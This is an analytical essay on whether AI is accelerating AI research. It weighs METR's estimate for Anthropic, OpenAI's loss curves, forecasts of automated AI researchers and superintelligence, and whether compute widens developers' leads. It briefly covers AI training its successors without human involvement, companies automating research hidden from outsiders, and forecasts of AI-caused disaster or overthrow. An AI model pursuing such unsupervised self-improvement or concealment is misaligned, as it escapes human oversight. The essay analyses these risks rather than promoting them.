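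The self-reports are consistent with many speeds of progress besides a doubling. Greenblatt's formula implies that a twelvefold individual gain makes progress 3.9 times as fast, while Anthropic's estimate that doubling the speed of progress takes about a fortyfold gain implies 1.6 times. Because self-reports also tend to overstate gains, they add little evidence for a doubling in particular.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop further progress within 12 months and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident that its latest view is right. Experiment compute might also become a serious bottleneck only later, when agents can design far more experiments than the chips can run.

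### How much readers have to trust METR

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. The public version has a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

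METR acknowledges that this makes readers rely on its judgment far more than they should have to. Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, according to METR's text (which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it into one picture.

Despite the redactions, outsiders can check the 1.9 by fitting their own lines to METR's published chart of the AECI scores. They can't check the finding on compute, the 80% or the absence of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, ETV Bharat reports. He had seen the internal data too, so his agreement suggests that METR didn't misread it badly, but as a co-founder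 he isn't independent.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks mix the effects of several kinds of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published a measure of *pretraining* alone, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

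OpenAI tests how well its models predict code from its own software that it holds back for this purpose. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results on the open mathematical problems that OpenAI uses as tests. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

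*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. This is a much sharper break than Anthropic's, yet OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

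In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) explains how this could happen without AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the accumulated ideas and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

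The years before the break fit this account. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If OpenAI then caught up, the comparison with this slow period makes the factor of seven look more impressive than it is. Between GPT-3.5 and the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. The pace since February 2026 is less than three times that average.

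Measurement error could also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 950 larger tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.95 per token. It would look about 0.05 worse, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. Thezvi also notes that OpenAI has little held-back data, and reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artifact, but doubts that it is.

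Progress on loss and progress on benchmarks can accelerate at different times because they respond to different advances. Reasoning models made OpenAI's systems far more capable from 2024 onward, while pretraining loss barely changed. OpenAI also expects progress on loss to slow as models approach the limit of how predictable text is, even if each small gain then makes a larger difference to what the models can do.

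Anthropic has since published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its loss has also fallen over time, but Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on RL. A breakthrough in RL would not show up in a loss curve, so the curve can't be used to determine whether AI caused the rise in Anthropic's benchmark scores.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

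METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a current trend of 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. If a normal pace for a leading developer would have been 20 points a year, Anthropic is now progressing only 1.45 times as fast as normal.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from large-scale RL as OpenAI, but a year later. The 2024 acceleration in the best ECI scores came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no speed-up that year. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, as OpenAI's had earlier. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

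METR's finding on compute is evidence against one version of this idea, in which Anthropic began to increase its RL compute faster. But the company could have found a better way to do RL, which wouldn't show up in its compute records. METR thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly on what has happened since.

For METR to be right about October 2026, the other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. Nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after Anthropic's break, so these two changes would have had to nearly cancel out. This is possible, because the benefit of expanding RL is temporary, but it would be a convenient coincidence. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, yet nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores. If agents can nearly double the pace of progress, those scores should have accelerated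 a second time, unless the heaviest use is too recent to have affected OpenAI's released models. However, METR found signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months. Increasingly capable agents would explain that rise, unlike a late benefit from RL.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have gained a lot at once by training a bigger model. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that if Anthropic used more compute for this model than its usual trend would predict, progress might return to a slower pace with later models.

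According to thezvi, a one-time jump could explain the public models alone, but the unreleased ones kept improving quickly after Mythos Preview. METR also rejects a jump as the whole explanation. Dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well, which would mean that the jump accounts for nearly a third of the apparent increase in speed and most of the acceleration remains. Dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased entries are versions of models that Anthropic released. If so, METR had fewer independent data points than appear on its chart, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

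The acceleration might also be mainly in work that is easy to check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. Anthropic may also tune its models to its own benchmarks. That can't fully explain the late-2025 break, which also appears in Epoch AI's public index. But both indexes favor tasks with clear answers.

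Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmarks with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. Naam finds that the gap between benchmark results and performance in real use is widening, which suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how fast models improve as well as how good they are.

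Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can test whether its models show the same gap. METR thinks there could also be errors in the other direction, because AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. OpenAI's published success rates on real tasks improved considerably during 2026, but they don't go back far enough to show whether they improved faster than before.

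## Forecasts of recursive self-improvement

If AI already makes Anthropic's research much faster, AI may soon be able to do the research without people. Published forecasts range from early 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses three milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an *Automated Coder* (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) as an AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers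 without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead estimates the chance that a leading model will train its own successor without human involvement (*Automating AI Research*, 2026). OpenAI's "automated AI researcher" is a less demanding idea. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human input, so people could still be involved.

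| Event | Date or probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | goal of March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Model trains its successor | 30% for 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Clark, May 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |

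These events need not happen in order of difficulty or close together. A model could train a slightly better successor with known methods while still being worse at research than the best human researchers. A company with a SAR might take years to reach TED-AI if the remaining skills depend on data it can't generate.

Some forecasts are about AI's consequences rather than its abilities. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and reports that even most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

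### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a measured trend continues. For METR's time horizon, the calculation is:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

The time horizon at 80% success reached three hours in April 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The time horizon an Automated Coder would need is harder to choose; AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimate from three years to one. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, going from three hours to one year takes 9.4 doublings, and going to three years takes 11.

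| Doubling time | Reaches one year | Reaches three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 5.5 months | August 2030 | April 2031 |
| 7 months (roughly the pace before 2024) | October 2031 | September 2032 |

The same update shortened the project's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. In this table, a change from 5.5 to 4 months makes the one-year date 14 months earlier.

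The forecast also depends on the starting point. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the task length at 80% success was about 15 minutes in the first seven months of 2026. If we start from 15 minutes in April, a four-month doubling time moves the forecast from June 2029 to August 2030. However, the one-year target refers to METR's benchmark, so an Automated Coder might not need to manage year-long tasks in real work.

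Lifland and colleagues point out that no finite time horizon may be enough for an Automated Coder, and that people strongly disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. If each doubling does take less time, all the dates in the table are too late.

Forecasters also have to guess how much a given time horizon would speed up research. *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth at tenfold a year, estimated that models would need a time horizon of about six months to double the speed of a company's research, and would reach that in early 2028. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI had nearly doubled the speed of research there by October 2026.

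A second trend is the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the share grows linearly, it would reach 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by a constant factor over each equal period. The odds rose about 35-fold in those six months, and another such rise would bring the share to 92% by February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. People would still supervise the work even if the share reached 100%.

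Lifland and colleagues base their preferred simple forecast on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1, which means no help, counts as zero. Kokotajlo starts with a twofold uplift in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an Automated Coder in May 2028.

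Anthropic's staff surveys support much faster growth. Staff estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. If uplift really was 4 in August and doubled every 3.5 months, the target date would be late May 2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's. He chose more cautious numbers partly because he thinks employees overestimate uplift and partly because he gives weight to other researchers' impressions.

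### Simulating progress

Simulations can include feedback that a simple trend leaves out. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* simulated how METR's time horizon might grow until AI reached superhuman coding, using a range of values for each unknown quantity. The project's later AI Futures Model also simulates how automation speeds up further research, so it depends on many of the same uncertain quantities as the growth equation, including the returns to research effort.

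A forecast can depend more on the choice of equations than on the evidence. When the project revised its model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), this was due more to improvements in the model than to new data. The forecasters changed the model again in August 2026 because a developer has to train a new AI model before benefiting from most software improvements. This change made very fast acceleration less likely in the forecast.

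AI 2027 also needed assumptions about compute. Dean expected the world's supply to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and the leading company's share of it to rise about fourfold, giving that company about 40 times as much compute. He then divided the company's compute among training, customers, experiments and research agents.

Dean allotted experiments 6% of the company's compute in 2026 and 35% in late 2027. Based on his figures for the company's total, experiment compute would rise from 240,000 H100 equivalents to 5.25 million. If the share stayed at 6%, experiment compute would reach only 900,000 and, by Greenblatt's formula, research in late 2027 would go less than half as fast as with the 35% share.

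Agents' share hardly changes in 2027, but the scenario has progress speeding up enormously.

| 2027 | Compute for agents (H100 equivalents) | Stage of AI research ability | Speed of AI R&D, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 400,000 | superhuman coder | 4 times |
| April to June | 600,000 | superhuman coder | 10 times |
| July to September | 800,000 | superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |
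| October to December | 1 million | superintelligence | 2,000 times |

Agents get 2.5 times as much compute over the year, but research becomes 500 times faster, so most of the acceleration comes from assumptions about how good the agents become.

Dean's allocation doesn't independently support the AI 2027 scenario, because he chose it partly to fit the scenario's rapid progress. In the scenario, the company puts more compute into research because its agents are good, and the extra compute helps produce better agents. A real company might sell the compute instead. Dean expected the share of compute serving customers to fall, though the amount would still grow. Revenue has since risen faster than the scenario assumed, which makes selling compute more attractive. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic was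 earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

### Asking experts

Surveys can draw on knowledge that no model includes, but experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project discusses, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition. Answers also changed when the survey asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability.

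In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical questions. The experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. These forecasts are now mostly out of date, because METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic already has an upper end of threefold.

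In June 2026, the institute's larger panel gave much later dates for general AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it arrives at all. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The task length was three hours in April 2026, and even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in February 2027. The experts seem either to have expected a sharp slowdown or not to have followed the recent data. Their dates for general AI may still be right, since those depend on much more than software.

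### The November 2026 update

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters still disagreed widely about when an Automated Coder would arrive. Their forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
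| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In April, Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He gave even odds that a SAR, which is harder, would arrive before 2029, while Lifland's median for a SAR was around 2030. On November 10, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all predicted a SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot.

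METR's report was the biggest reason. It implies that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the forecast chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
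|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in *research taste* (skill at choosing what to try) continues | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | late 2027 |
| Staff-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic's employees and records suggest about the company. An error in those sources would shift several of the dates together.

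Keeping only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate means relying on a small minority that the forecasters had considered unlikely. In most of these runs, AI already has very good research taste. If the simulation missed METR's result because its equations are wrong, discarding the other runs won't correct them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

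In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to the old trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that had happened at Anthropic, AI and everything else would account for a factor of about 1.5 in an overall 1.9-fold speed-up.

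He also finds the staff's reports of uplift implausible. In the model he uses, making each researcher seven times faster is worth far more than hiring seven times as many, because some work can't be divided. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked about similar trades, their answers implied only a 1.3-fold increase in speed. His argument is a strong objection to forecasts that rely on reported uplift, but METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

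Tadepalli's most important objection concerns superintelligence. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a later milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect TED-AI much later often accept that AI may automate AI research, but think that other skills will need real-world data. METR's report has no evidence on whether they will. The case for a SAR in 2027 is therefore much stronger than the case for TED-AI before 2028.

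The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers went ahead at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Developers' goals

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target for its own staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the target "plausible" when he announced it in October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward it. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to the company's data. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full RSI safely, so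 it might delay or abandon the plan even if the technology were ready.

An ambitious target can help a company attract investors and staff. Clark notes that one startup, Recursive Superintelligence, raised $500 million to automate AI research. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its goals, as it did with the research intern goal. But a goal can affect what happens, because the company directs people and compute toward it.

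Clark's 60% is a forecast, but he too has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. He bases the forecast on public evidence. For example, AI's success rate at reproducing the results of research papers from their code rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a harder test, in which agents train small models to perform better, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams.

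He argues that most AI research consists of scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it, so AI could automate much of the work without radical new ideas. He gives only a 30% probability for 2027 because some creativity still seems necessary, and in May 2026 he saw only weak signs of it in AI. This reason for delay is less convincing since September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to a Millennium Prize problem. However, mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and an AI that is creative in mathematics may have poor judgment about which training experiments to run.

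Outsiders have been skeptical of some company forecasts. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Before METR's findings, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%.

### How past forecasts have done

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

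| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematical problem | about 2054 | September 2026 |

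Forecasters did well on some shorter-term questions. In a survey that Epoch AI assessed, the median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he expected progress to slow toward its pre-2024 pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, made predictions about software engineering and found them much too conservative a month later, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026).

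This record is a good reason to distrust late dates that assume progress will soon slow, but it is much weaker evidence for a feedback loop. A forecaster could have predicted benchmark scores correctly by assuming that companies would keep buying chips and expanding reinforcement learning, without any view about AI improving itself. Revenue depends on what customers will pay and can grow quickly even if research does not. All these forecasts also cover the same boom, so many misses in the same direction may have a single cause.

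AI 2027's good record has the same limitation. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario's most extreme acceleration comes in 2027, so its accuracy up to 2026 hardly tests that part.

The most relevant forecasts concern how much AI would speed up research. Greenblatt expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and METR's own staff did not expect a substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate of 1.7 is right, forecasters underestimated AI's effect on research speed as well as its benchmark performance. So far, this is only one estimate from one company.

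## Whether research compute widens the lead between developers

METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. How a speedup there affects the lead between developers depends on whether competitors speed up too, and on whether we measure the lead in months or in capability. A lead in months is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, while a lead in capability is how much better the leader's models are at a given moment. When progress gets faster, the lead in capability can grow while the lead in months stays the same.

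### What three months are worth

Suppose two developers improve their software along the same path, with one always three months behind. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is better by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 4.5), or about 1.6. At ten times that pace, quality doubles about every two weeks, and the leader's software is better by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 0.45), or about 100.

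At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 7 ECI points for each tripling of algorithmic efficiency, a factor of 1.6 is about 3 points. A factor of 100 is about 30 points, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

The gap would open gradually. In the example by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months. The table shows software quality for a leader on that path and a follower three months behind, with the leader's starting quality set to 1.

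| Months since the start | Leader's software quality | Follower's software quality | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| 10.5 | 8 | 3.7 | 2.2 times |
| 14 | 32 | 9.4 | 3.4 times |
| 16 | 128 | 20 | 6.3 times |
| 17 | 512 | 37 | 14 times |

The advantage is only 14-fold at the end because most of the acceleration happens in the three months that the follower hasn't reached yet. If progress then held steady at ten times today's pace, the advantage would rise to about 100-fold over the next three months.

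All of this holds only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a three-month lead amounts to fewer and fewer doublings, and the gap between the leader and the follower narrows.

### Overtaking by moving chips

If the follower moves chips from serving customers to running research agents, and so moves along the path twice as fast, it needs 10 months to finish instead of 20 (the leader's 17 plus the three it is behind). It catches up with the leader after three months and finishes about seven months before the leader does. When it finishes, its software is about 70 times as good as the leader's.

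In the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of agents raised to the power λ, so doubling the speed takes 2^(1/λ) times as many agents. The last column assumes that agents start with 4% of the developer's compute, which was Dean's guess for 2026.

| λ | Increase in agents' compute | Agents' new share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16% |
| 1 | 2 times | 8% |
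| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 7% |

These shares understate how hard it is to overtake the leader, because the equation leaves out experiments. Greenblatt's formula includes them, and under it the follower would need either 3.5 times as much research labor, or twice as much labor and twice as much experiment compute. Experiments may use far more chips than the agents do, so doubling both labor and experiment compute could require most of the chips that now serve customers.

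The example also assumes that the follower has as many chips as the leader and equally good methods. It ignores training time, copying and lost revenue. Its least realistic assumption is that the leader does nothing in response. If the leader doubled its speed too, it would finish in 8.5 months and the follower in 10. The lead would be half as long in months, but the leader would still finish with a 14-fold advantage, because both developers would make the same progress in half the time.

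The leader might not notice in time to respond. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use such systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it. Customers might notice tighter usage limits, but high demand can also cause those. The Chinese developer Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026 because of high demand for its Kimi K3 model, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

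An acceleration therefore makes a lead more valuable, because a lead of the same few months brings a bigger advantage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. The acceleration also makes a lead less secure, because a follower that once had to hire staff and wait for new data centers could catch up by reassigning chips it already has.

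A lead from having more chips is much harder to lose than a lead from starting early. With ten times as many agents, a developer at the same level of software quality progresses about three times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 25 times as fast at λ = 1.4. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can't make up the difference by shifting compute from customers to research, so it has to find ways to improve that use less compute.

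### Catching up with less compute

Many followers are in roughly that position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay examines whether each way of catching up helps the follower more than the leader. An idea that makes both of them twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

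Developers that are behind probably can't rely on better ideas to catch up. A shortage of chips pushes them toward efficient designs, and DeepSeek has invented several. But the leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from algorithms that work best at large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

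Copying ideas is easier than discovering them. Followers learn from papers, gossip and new employees, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, other developers had their own within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. However, the leaders also read the literature and study open models, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas makes up for a tenfold gap in research compute.

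Copying should at least make research cheaper, because a follower can skip the experiments that failed. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute, so a follower that knew exactly what the final run should look like could spend roughly a tenth as much, which would just cancel a tenfold disadvantage. Real followers save much less. For each dollar spent on final training, even MiniMax spent 42% as much on research compute as OpenAI did, and most of that saving disappears if we leave out its video model.

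Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a practice loosely called *distillation*. This helps the follower far more than the leader. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks may have provided 100 billion tokens of data. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

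Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, and more so in a narrow field such as mathematics. But small models learn less from it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Followers must also still do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. Commentators on Kimi K3 mostly agree that distillation explains only part of its quality. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes many of its gains to its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model so far.

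A follower that stole the leader's model would not have to train its own. But it would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's compute, its research would remain much slower. The stolen model would also go out of date. If software improved at ten times today's pace, the leader's would be almost five times as good a month after the theft, so the follower would have to keep stealing newer models.

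Epoch AI concludes that followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can narrow the capability gap but probably can't close it, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. It also notes that leaders can run more of the best research agents. In April 2026 it thought these agents helped noticeably but not decisively, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

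### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the best public record of how followers are doing, because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies with much less compute than the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days these models took to match earlier scores by proprietary models. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

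Most other estimates of open models' lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including one based on a test of how well models understand photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

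| Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Raschka |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
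| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows are a reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions can end up in the training data. Neither is likely with a private benchmark. thezvi thought Kimi K3 was probably better on benchmarks than in practice and guessed it was six months behind.

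Even a lag of eight to ten months is short for a developer with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, a rate at which tenfold growth takes 20 months. If compute were all that mattered, such a follower would be about 20 months behind. Copying and distillation presumably account for much of the difference, although some developers in the table, certainly Amazon, have more than a tenth of the compute.

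The lags show no clear trend. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking for most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag on the ECI grew from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, and the gap in capability grew from about 7 points to 8. These changes are small, and a single release can shift the average.

Mozilla calculates in a report that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But other estimates put the doubling time for the best closed models at about four months, and at that rate the gap would hardly close. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight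 AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. thezvi wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now." dprkay's figures for Anthropic put three months of progress at about 4 AECI points before October 2025 and about 7 since. The acceleration that METR found would therefore have nearly doubled the size of a three-month lead in points.

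Such a lead helps the leader pull further ahead more if better models add more to research effort. If each ECI point raises research effort by 9%, as Anthropic's engineers' reports imply, an eight-point lead doubles the leader's research effort relative to the follower's. If each point raises it by 1.5% to 3%, as Naam's range implies, the same lead adds only 13% to 27%. The leader also faces harder problems, because it has already made the easier improvements that the follower can still copy.

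### When the best models stay internal

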